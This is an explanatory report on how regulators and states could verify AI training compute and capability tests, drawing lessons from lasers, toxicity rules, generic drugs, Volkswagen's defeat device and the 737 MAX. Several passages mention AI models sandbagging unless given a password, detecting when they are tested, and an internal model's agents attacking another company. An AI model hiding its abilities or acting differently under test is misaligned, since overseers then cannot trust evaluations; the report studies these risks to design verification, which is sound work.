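Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which need a building, electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it, measuring size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One satellite image classifier cited in the paper found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below.

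An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, the times are roughly as follows.

| H100s at the site | Visible to satellites? | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Usually | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | Rarely | 290 days | 8 years |

A developer could therefore exceed the EU's threshold in a month at a site near the limit of what satellites can reveal. It could also split a run between several smaller sites. These estimates also assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

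Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, because most chips that serve customers can also train models. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete about twelve training runs of 10^26 operations in a year, or none. Power use is also inconclusive, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads too. Company accounts show total spending, but a single 10^26-operation run, which Heim and Koessler estimate at $70 million, would be hard to pick out.

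A regulator with legal access can ask for cloud invoices and each job's logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator declares what its chips did and an inspector checks the declaration, partly by rerunning some of the work. The inspector then adds up the verified use to see whether enough chip time is left for a secret run.

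An inspector's count of operations is not exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run declared as 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25. If the inspector allowed for this but the operator had repeated nothing, the operator could use the extra 5 × 10^24 operations for something else.

### The traces that capability leaves

Outsiders can estimate training compute when a developer publishes the size of its model and training data. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, and few public compute estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. However, ARC Prize was able to publish test scores for one of them, GPT-6 Astra.

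Outsiders see almost no evidence of a model's abilities when a company uses it only internally. They learned of the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in because its agents attacked another company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that checks on public products would miss secret uses such as cyberattacks and unsafe research. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tester's account and send it different answers from those other users get.

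| Observer | Training compute | Capability of a released model | Capability of an internal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator with legal access | Records and inspections | Full tests | Full tests, if it knows the model exists |
| The public | Estimates, mostly for open models | Tests through the ordinary service | Leaks |
| A rival state | Satellite images, chip sales, spying | Tests through the ordinary service, if available | Spying |

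The common claim therefore holds in the first row and for internal models, but not for a member of the public examining a closed commercial model. A rival state can estimate a country's total computing power more accurately than the amount used to build any one model.

### Finding the model and getting access

To verify a capability result, an inspector has to learn that the model exists, get access to it, confirm that it is the model in use, and reproduce the reported score. Because of the first step, capability checks depend partly on compute checks, since months of unexplained chip use may be the best sign of a hidden model. Intelligence agencies could also look for the model's effects on the economy or on military operations, but Scher and Thiergart think that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect this way.

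A law can require a company to give inspectors access to its model, while a treaty partner gets only the access the other state has agreed to. Sending prompts and reading the answers may be enough for a fixed set of questions. Drawing out a model's full capabilities can require fine-tuning it or examining its internal workings, and that access also gives inspectors more opportunity to steal the model.

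### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

A developer could give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. The cryptographic fingerprints proposed earlier for secret test questions can help here, because they work on any file, including a model's weights. The check would go like this:

1. During the test, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the weights and the software running them, and signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip.
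2. The chips that run the model in normal use do the same.
3. The inspector compares the signed fingerprints. If they match, the weights and software are the same, and the inspector has seen neither.

This works only if the chip's owner can't extract the key or tamper with the calculation. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that runs only approved code and hides the data even from the machine's owner. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this kind of proof was one to four years away. Nvidia's version then worked on only one chip at a time, but Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which would fill the memory of ten H100s.

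Newer hardware may have removed that limit, but security is the harder problem. Nvidia didn't design the feature to resist advanced physical attacks, and a state trying to cheat would have the chips in its own building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an assessment that the strictest level of auditing, which includes surprise inspections and destructive tests of sample chips, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Ordinary inspections could start now, but they require many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

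*If you can't trust then verify* describes another approach, a "Glass Perimeter", in which a device at the edge of the data centre copies every outgoing file to a computer that belongs to the inspecting side. That computer fingerprints each file, so the operator can't later change its account of what the model produced. The design is at an early stage.

A fingerprint taken during outside testing may not match the released model, because any update to the weights changes it and developers often modify a model between testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof log of every change, which could prove that the released model is a slightly altered version of the tested one. The fingerprint would also have to cover the harness, since Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on it.

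Even matching fingerprints wouldn't expose a model that hides its abilities. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Every inspector would get the same low score. Inspectors might find the password in the training code and data, but the code may be the developer's most sensitive secret.

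### Whether two governments get the same score

In a joint exercise in late 2024, government AI institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each ran Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. The model's weights were public, so access and model substitution were not concerns. Their first results on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, still differed by more than 5 percentage points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to different token limits and different ways of extracting the final answer. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent.

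| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the measure used earlier to compare laboratories, a value above 1 means a real disagreement. The British and American scores on GSM8K give about 1.0, so chance could just about explain the remaining gap. On SQuAD2.0 they give about 9. The teams had deliberately used different prompts on that test, and the Americans had spent extra time improving theirs. With a legal cut-off of 80, the model would have been covered in the United States and exempt in the other two countries.

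*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, in February 2025, that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The exercise measured what models tend to do rather than what they can do, so it provides little evidence about capability triggers.

The third exercise covered models that use tools. Testers from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on cybersecurity tasks, starting from the same settings of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens for each. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. In a separate part on fraud and data leaks,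 AI models marking the transcripts disagreed with human markers about a quarter of the time.

Two governments can therefore get nearly the same result on a simple test if they share the weights, the code and the logs. Nobody has shown this for a closed frontier model or between rivals. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members of the network, including the United States but not China.

### What states would hide from each other

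Like a domestic regulator, the inspecting state would want to keep its test questions secret. But the state under inspection would want to read them first, because a test can be used to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could reveal a military weakness. Even the scores can be sensitive. A high score on finding flaws in power stations would reveal an offensive capability that a government might prefer to keep secret. And inspectors with direct access to the model's weights might copy them.

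Experts from neutral countries could review the test questions, or both sides could build a data centre they trust and run the tests there. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a jointly built AI tester. A state could still refuse a test it considered too revealing, but other states might take the refusal as a sign of cheating. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

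Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify such rules. Three rely on chips, network monitors or sensors, and still need substantial research. The other three are national intelligence, whistleblowers and staff interviews. States could use these sooner, but with less certain results. Combining methods helps if their weaknesses are unrelated. A cheating state with a 20 percent chance of evading one such method and a 5 percent chance of evading another would have a 1 percent chance of evading both.

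The treaty banning biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the treaty still has no standing inspection system. Negotiations to create one failed partly because of disputes over commercial secrets. A model's civilian and military capabilities are similarly hard to separate, whereas inspectors can at least count chips.

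### What the treaty proposals measure

The treaty proposals of 2025 mostly limit compute. The table uses figures collected by Koopmanschap and Barten, with chip speeds converted into H100 equivalents. The US–China draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by those two countries.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Chips licensed or monitored above |
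| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |

*A Narrow Path* has the only capability-based threshold in their list. It would also require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable. Someone would have to test the model before and after a modification to know whether that rule applied.

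The chip limits in the last column are all well below the 10,000 H100s that satellites can usually reveal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. A few companies make the most advanced chips and their key components, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s and gathered in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in three days.

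The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on how large a data centre must be before it is subject to inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, so inspecting them all would take a similar amount of work or less. The same estimate put the number above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the power used by 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000. Visiting these as often as the agency visits nuclear facilities would take an inspectorate roughly 8 to 23 times as large.

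A treaty could add capability tests for the models that states declare. Baker and colleagues give one example, a rule requiring states to test their frontier models at regular intervals of training compute or benchmark performance. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and wants national AI institutes to develop the technology together. Repeating the 2024 exercise with Chinese testers and an open model would be a sensible early project, since neither side would have to reveal any weights.

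## Tests that classify or certify products in other industries

Governments already share test standards for some dangerous products. *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*, a rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, sorts chemicals that are poisonous to swallow into four categories by dose. Guidance from ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, uses the same cut-off doses.

A company may sell a chemical in any of these categories, but the category determines which warnings and precautions the law requires. Similarly, a model that reaches the cut-off for a capability trigger can usually still be sold, but the law imposes more duties. Other tests determine whether a company may sell a product at all. For example, a generic drug that fails its comparison with the original can't go on the market. Manufacturers usually want a low result when a test classifies their product, but they want to pass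 when it determines whether they can sell it.

### Laser classes

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Laser products* classifies a laser by the strongest radiation that can reach a person during operation. The table gives the main classes for a continuous visible beam. Its power limits come from the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), and its hazard descriptions come from *Laser Products and Instruments*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration.

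| Class | Maximum power | Hazard | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | About 0.0004 milliwatts | Considered non-hazardous | Protective housing, with safety interlocks if opening it would expose someone |
| II | 1 milliwatt | Rises with long direct viewing | Warning label, signal that the laser is on, means of blocking the beam |
| IIIa | 5 milliwatts | A brief look into the beam can be hazardous | Stronger warning label |
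| IIIb | 500 milliwatts | Immediate danger to eyes and skin | Key switch, remote shut-off connector, signal before the beam starts |
| IV | No maximum | Reflections are dangerous too, and the beam may start a fire | Manual reset after certain interruptions |

The class can also limit what a manufacturer may sell a laser for. Lasers for surveying or light shows normally can't exceed Class IIIa.

The regulation requires testers to set all of a laser's controls to produce the highest emission and to place the detector where it picks up the most radiation. This rule settles the laser equivalent of the elicitation problem. Testing at the maximum is practical for a laser because its manual lists a limited number of controls, whereas an AI tester can always try another prompt or harness.

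A laser's class can depend on how testers measure its light. If people are unlikely to view the beam through binoculars or similar instruments, testers measure the light passing through a 7-millimetre opening. Otherwise they generally use a 50-millimetre opening, which can let in more light and put the same laser in a higher class. If testers use the smaller opening but the larger one would have led to a higher class, the manual must warn users that optical instruments increase the danger. This is similar to publishing an AI model's scores on two test harnesses, except that the law specifies which result determines the class.

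Tests used to certify a laser must account for measurement error and for any increase in emission as the laser ages. A business that modifies a certified laser in a way that affects its regulated performance counts as its manufacturer and must certify it again. The EU's one-third rule for AI models instead depends on how much compute the modification used.

### Toxicity categories

The usual measure of acute toxicity is the LD50, the single dose expected to kill half of the test animals, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower LD50 means a more poisonous chemical. US workplace and pesticide rules divide this scale differently, as OSHA's criteria and University of Maryland Extension's *EPA Signal Words According to Toxicity Categories* (2021) show.

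| LD50 when swallowed | Workplace category | Pesticide category and signal word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 | 1 | I, "Danger" and "Poison" |
| 5 to 50 | 2 | I, "Danger" and "Poison" |
| 50 to 300 | 3 | II, "Warning" |
| 300 to 500 | 4 | II, "Warning" |
| 500 to 2,000 | 4 | III, "Caution" |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | None | III, "Caution" |
| Over 5,000 | None | IV, "Caution" or no word |

The measurement doesn't determine where the cut-offs should be. Two regulators can accept the same LD50 and still choose different categories because they are concerned with different users and duties.

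According to J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, a pesticide that is in Category I because it is poisonous must carry a skull and crossbones and the word "Poison" in red, as well as a signal word. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) listed an LD50 of 50 or less as one ground for considering restrictions on who could use an outdoor granular pesticide, if birds or mammals were likely to be exposed.

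The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), on major industrial accidents, bases a site's duties on the toxicity category and quantity of the chemicals it holds. A site with 5 tonnes of Category 1 chemicals must meet the lower tier of duties, which includes having a written accident-prevention policy. At 20 tonnes, it reaches the upper tier and must also prepare a full safety report and emergency plans. The thresholds for Category 2 are 50 and 200 tonnes.

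### Classifying mixtures without testing them

The US workplace rule doesn't require companies to test chemicals. They can classify them from existing data, and for acute toxicity a test of the whole mixture takes precedence if one exists. If there is no such test, companies use six bridging rules to apply results from similar mixtures:

- **Dilution:** adding a substance no more toxic than the least toxic original ingredient leaves the category unchanged, or the company can recalculate it.
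- **Batches:** a new batch from the same manufacturer keeps the old result unless there is reason to think its toxicity has changed.
- **Concentration:** a mixture in Category 1 stays there if the company increases the share of its Category 1 ingredients.
- **Interpolation:** a mixture whose concentrations lie between those of two tested mixtures in the same category, with the same ingredients, shares their category.
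- **Similar ingredients:** a company can replace one ingredient with the same amount of another in the same category, if neither affects the toxicity of the rest.
- **Aerosols:** a spray keeps the original mixture's category if the propellant doesn't affect its toxicity.

If none of these applies, the company can estimate the mixture's toxicity from its ingredients:

100 / *T* = *C*₁/*T*₁ + *C*₂/*T*₂ + …

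The formula divides each ingredient's concentration, in percent, by its LD50, adds the results, and divides 100 by the total to estimate the mixture's LD50. Suppose a cleaning fluid is 10 percent of a chemical with an LD50 of 20, and the rest is water, which the formula ignores. The total is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, so the fluid's estimated LD50 is 100 ÷ 0.5, or 200. This puts the fluid in workplace Category 3, although the chemical itself is in Category 2.

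The rule for batches would transfer well to exact copies of a model in another file format. Interpolation would be much riskier, because a merged model can outperform all the models it combines, as Sakana AI's did.

Chemicals can also become more dangerous in combination. OSHA therefore requires companies to consider all available information about such effects, and companies need sufficient data to lower a mixture's hazard category on the grounds that its ingredients counteract each other. Under a similar rule for modified AI models, a credible sign of increased capability could raise a model's classification, but lowering it would require a test.

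### Generic drugs

To sell a generic drug in the United States, a company generally has to show that the body absorbs it in much the same way as the original. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual study, in which the same volunteers take both products on separate occasions, in random order. Researchers compare the peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time.

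For each measure, they calculate the ratio of the generic's average to the original's and a 90 percent confidence interval, a range that reflects the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. According to the agency's earlier *Guidance for Industry*, the whole interval, not just the ratio, should usually lie between 80 and 125 percent. The limits are symmetrical in that if one product delivers 80 percent as much as another, the other delivers 125 percent as much as the first.

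Suppose a generic delivers 90 percent as much drug as the original in a study, and absorption varies by 25 percent between doses in the same person. With 12 volunteers, the interval runs from about 75 to 108 percent and the generic fails, but with 36 it runs from about 82 to 99 percent and the generic passes. A company that runs a small, imprecise study therefore mainly reduces its own chance of passing.

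An AI equivalence clause would reverse this incentive, because a developer would benefit from failing to show equivalence. Suppose a reference model solves 60 of the 100 flawed programs and a new model solves 57. The ratio is 95 percent, but if the results are independent, the interval runs from about 78 to 116 percent. Under the drug rule, the new model would not count as equivalent, so the law would not cover it. A shorter test would widen the interval and make coverage even easier to avoid.

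The AI law should therefore cover a model unless the whole interval is below 80 percent. A model that solved 40 programs would have an interval of about 52 to 85 percent and would be covered. If it solved 160 of 400 programs while the reference model solved 240, the top of the interval would be about 75 percent, and the model would be exempt. This rule would give the developer a reason to pay for a longer test.

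The drug rules also restrict selective reporting. Applicants must submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including pilot studies and failed ones. The same limits don't suit every drug. FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2001, covers separate methods for drugs whose absorption varies widely and drugs for which a small change in dose can do serious harm.

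### Medical devices and accumulated differences

US regulators also use comparison to decide whether companies can sell many medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* describes two main routes for devices that need review before sale. A manufacturer can provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective, or show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The second route, known as 510(k), is usually much cheaper and faster. Jeffrey Shapiro, a lawyer specialising in device regulation, cites 2,895 clearances by this route and 44 full approvals in the 2013 fiscal year.

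The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that since 1990 manufacturers have been able to compare a new device with one that reached the market after the 1976 law. Each device can therefore serve as the standard for the next. If every new version performed 5 percent worse than the last on some measure, the tenth would perform only about 60 percent as well as the original (0.95^10).

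According to MedCity News, the Institute concluded that 510(k) could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness while it relied on equivalence to any previously cleared device. The Institute recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it. One example of the risk is DePuy's ASR metal-on-metal hip implant, which the company recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. In a 2013 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the implant's 510(k) clearance through a chain of comparisons going back more than five decades.

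Generic drugs mostly avoid this problem because each is compared with a reference product chosen by the FDA, ordinarily the original. Two generics may differ, but the differences can't build up over successive generations. An AI law that exempted models for being similar to earlier exempt ones would have the same weakness as 510(k), unless it required comparison with a fixed reference model.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

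In the United States, the diesel cars at the centre of the Volkswagen scandal were allowed to emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile over their useful life. Technicians measured this in a laboratory, with the car's wheels on rollers, while a driver followed a published sequence of speeds.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the official emissions test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, it used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the emissions controls worked fully. On the road, the software made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

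Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in a study published in 2014. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had paid them to measure diesel cars on American roads, where it expected good results. They put portable instruments in three cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was mostly within it. Yet both Volkswagens had passed the official test in California's laboratory.

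Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled its cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's regulator then tested the updated cars with changed driving sequences and found that emissions were still too high. The regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device. About 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat software.

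In 2016 the UK Department for Transport reported on tests of 37 popular diesel models. It found no similar cheating software in other companies' cars, but the newer models emitted an average of about 500 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, more than six times the laboratory limit of 80. Manufacturers had set many cars to reduce their emissions controls in cool weather, which they said protected the engine.

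From September 2017, the EU required new car models to pass a road test as well. The test is a drive of 90 to 120 minutes in normal traffic, with portable instruments on board. Cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, and regulators later cut this to 1.43 times, or 114 milligrams. Independent tests found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from cars approved under these rules. But in 2020 the campaign group Transport & Environment reported that two new diesel models released bursts of particles, which the official tests largely left out, while their filters cleaned themselves.

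An AI regulator could similarly buy access to a model through an ordinary account and vary the test without warning. This would be a useful check on the developer's results, but only for released models. An AI model may also detect a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect the emissions test.

### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on manufacturers' staff to do much of the work of certifying aircraft. It authorises some Boeing employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf, although Boeing pays them. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, several inquiries examined this arrangement. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

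The House transportation committee's 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the result but didn't tell the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

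Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that important certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The 737 MAX was an amended version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the panel also criticised the practice of examining mainly the changes from an earlier aircraft, because this could miss their effect on the whole design.

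Unlike some other inquiries, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep improving it. That December, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who carry it out, restricted delegation of critical design features that the agency had not yet reviewed, and prohibited interference with authorised staff.

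A government that let AI developers' employees or licensed evaluators run its tests would also need enough experts of its own to question their work. It would need to be told directly about any change to the model after the assessment, since the FAA's failure was partly that information known to some people never reached the decision-makers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of these industries have more settled units of measurement than AI does. A milliwatt of light is the same in every laboratory, and the US laser rules have applied to products made since August 1976. A leading AI benchmark can become useless within a year, and researchers still disagree about how to measure many dangerous abilities.

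But physical tests aren't always consistent. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) compared repeated studies of up to 2,441 chemicals and found that a second study put a chemical in the same category only about 60 percent of the time. For eye irritation in rabbits, *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies* cites agreement of 73 percent for the most severe category but only 16 percent for the mildest.

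Toxicologists can estimate the error in their tests, unlike AI testers dealing with weak elicitation. Karmaus and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about a factor of 1.7 in either direction, so a measured LD50 of 50 could represent anything from about 29 to 87. Regulators can also tolerate unreliable toxicity tests partly because many of the resulting duties, such as warning labels, are inexpensive. The same margin of error would be much harder to defend if a result could stop a company from releasing its main product.

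These products also have a narrower range of uses than general-purpose AI models. A drug has an approved dose and a laser's manual describes how to operate it, so testers can reproduce the expected conditions of use fairly well, even if some people misuse the product. The same AI model may help one person write a letter and another attack a hospital's computers, and the danger depends on the user's skills as well as the model's.

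Most of these products change little after sale, and laser testers can allow for ageing in advance. But an AI model can gain new abilities from a better harness even if its developer never changes the weights. Cars and aircraft are closer to AI in this respect because software controls part of their behaviour, and manufacturers can change that software after a test. Regulators therefore have to keep testing vehicles already in use.

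## Combining compute and test results in one rule

Most AI models don't need approval before release, so a regulator doesn't automatically know which ones to test. If it tested them all, it would spend most of its money on harmless models. Training compute can help it choose which to test. A law can combine compute with test results in several ways, which differ in how many dangerous and harmless models they cover and in who has to run the tests.

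### Six possible rules

In the table, "threshold" means a compute threshold and "cut-off" means a test score.

| Rule | The law covers a model if | If nobody tests the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute alone | It is above the threshold | Covered if above the threshold |
| Tests alone | It reaches the cut-off | Not covered |
| Either | It is above the threshold or reaches the cut-off | Covered if above the threshold |
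| Both | It is above the threshold and reaches the cut-off | Not covered |
| Filter, then test | It is above the threshold, so the developer must have it tested, and it reaches the cut-off | The developer has broken the law |
| Presumption | It is above the threshold, unless tests show that it falls short of the cut-off | Covered if above the threshold |

If every model above the compute threshold takes the test, "both", "filter, then test" and the presumption all cover the same models, the ones that reach the test cut-off. But under "both", the regulator has to show that a model reached the cut-off before any duties apply. Under "filter, then test", the developer must have the model tested, even if it then scores below the cut-off. Under the presumption, the developer can skip the test if it accepts the duties.

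### One thousand models

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. Sixty models are above the compute threshold, including 16 of the dangerous ones. The tests flag 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the decimals in the table are averages.

| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models covered (of 20) | Harmless models covered (of 980) |
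| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute alone | 0 | 16 | 44 |
| Tests alone | 1,000 | 18 | 49 |
| Either | 940 | 19.6 | 90.8 |
| Both | 60 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Filter, then test | 60 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Presumption, if every developer tests | 60 | 14.4 | 2.2 |

"Either" requires only 940 tests because the law already covers the 60 models above the threshold.

A rule based on tests alone does little better than one based on compute alone, even though the test is fairly accurate. Under either rule, about 73 percent of the covered models are harmless. Harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless models produces more false alarms than there are dangerous models. Above the compute threshold, the ratio is less than 3 to 1, so testing only the models above the threshold lowers the harmless share of flagged models to 13 percent.

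The filter also saves a great deal of testing. Testing only the models above the threshold finds about one dangerous model for every four tests. Testing the 940 models below it would find 3.6 more, or one for every 260 tests. At the earlier estimate of 240 working days per full evaluation, those extra tests would occupy about 1,000 people for a year. That might still be worthwhile if a single missed model could cause a catastrophe, but a regulator would first look for a less laborious way to find it.

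### When developers choose whether to test

The three rules that look identical in the table give very different results if developers have a good idea of how their models would score and test only when it helps them.

If the law requires both conditions, a test can only add duties, so no developer runs one and the law covers no models unless the regulator does the testing. Under the presumption, the developers of the 44 harmless models test them to escape the duties, and the developers of the 16 dangerous ones don't. The law then covers all 16 dangerous models and about two harmless ones, after only 44 tests. This is better than having everyone test, because no dangerous model can pass by mistake.

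Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers have a "perverse" incentive not to investigate them. The objection applies fully to "tests alone" and "both". A presumption removes the incentive to avoid testing, but developers still benefit from a low score, and so from weak elicitation.

A developer could also repeat the test until its model passed. A dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing a single test, so if the errors are independent, its chance of passing at least once in five tries is 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). The law would therefore need to make developers submit every test result, including failures, just as applicants for generic drugs must submit every study. "Filter, then test" is safer in this respect if the regulator or an assigned evaluator runs the test.

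### Changing the accuracy of the test

The error rates of real tests aren't known, so the table shows how much the results depend on them. Each cell gives the dangerous models covered, then the harmless ones.

| Dangerous models caught, harmless models wrongly flagged | Tests alone | Either | Filter, then test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 5% | 18 and 49 | 19.6 and 90.8 | 14.4 and 2.2 |
| 60%, 5% | 12 and 49 | 18.4 and 90.8 | 9.6 and 2.2 |
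| 90%, 20% | 18 and 196 | 19.6 and 231.2 | 14.4 and 8.8 |
| 99%, 1% | 19.8 and 9.8 | 20.0 and 53.4 | 15.8 and 0.4 |

Weak elicitation could produce the 60 percent in the second row. At that rate, tests alone catch fewer dangerous models than compute alone, which catches 16. The filter misses more than half of the dangerous models, because it doesn't cover those below the compute threshold and wrongly exempts 6.4 of the 16 above it. If a regulator suspects that its tests are this poor, it shouldn't use them to exempt models from important duties.

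More false alarms mainly hurt the rules that test every model. In the third row, tests alone cover 196 harmless models, while the filter covers fewer than nine.

Even with a better test, the filter would miss the four dangerous models below the threshold. That number should grow as training becomes more efficient. If ten of the 20 dangerous models were below the threshold, the filter would catch only nine with the original test, while tests alone would still catch 18.

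A short general benchmark could catch some of these models. Suppose every model below the threshold takes one, and three of the four dangerous models and 94 of the 936 harmless ones score high enough to need the full test. The regulator then runs 157 full tests. If the two tests make independent errors, the law covers 6.9 harmless models and 17.1 dangerous ones, close to the 18 dangerous models it would catch if all 1,000 took the full test.

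The remaining dangerous model might be a specialised one that does badly on general questions. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design tool whose users reversed its goal so that it designed toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed tens of thousands, some already known as biochemical agents.

A lower compute threshold for specialised models could help. The 2023 executive order set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that outsiders may be unable to verify how much of the training data was biological. They add that in some fields, models need so little compute that no threshold would be practical.

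### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act combines its rebuttable presumption at 10^25 operations with a second route for models below the threshold, designation by the Commission.

In the example, the second route could be efficient if outside alerts were good. Suppose the Commission received alerts about ten models below the threshold, including two of the dangerous ones, and tested all ten. If every provider above the threshold also took the test, and the Commission released those with low scores, the law would cover 16.2 dangerous models and 2.6 harmless ones after 70 tests. Without useful alerts, the Commission would have to search through 940 models. The Act's actual rebuttal route is narrower than the one in this example, since it is meant for exceptional cases.

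Heim and Koessler interpret the Act as a filter, in which the compute threshold mainly triggers duties to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The code of practice can then base the model's required safeguards on the results. They acknowledge that the Act's duties to reduce risks and ensure cybersecurity seem to go further than a compute threshold should, and propose that the code vary these duties by capability.

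### Coverage in two US bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, uses compute to decide which models the government must test. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to provide the weights, code and training data on request. Those that refused couldn't release the model, even as an open one, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

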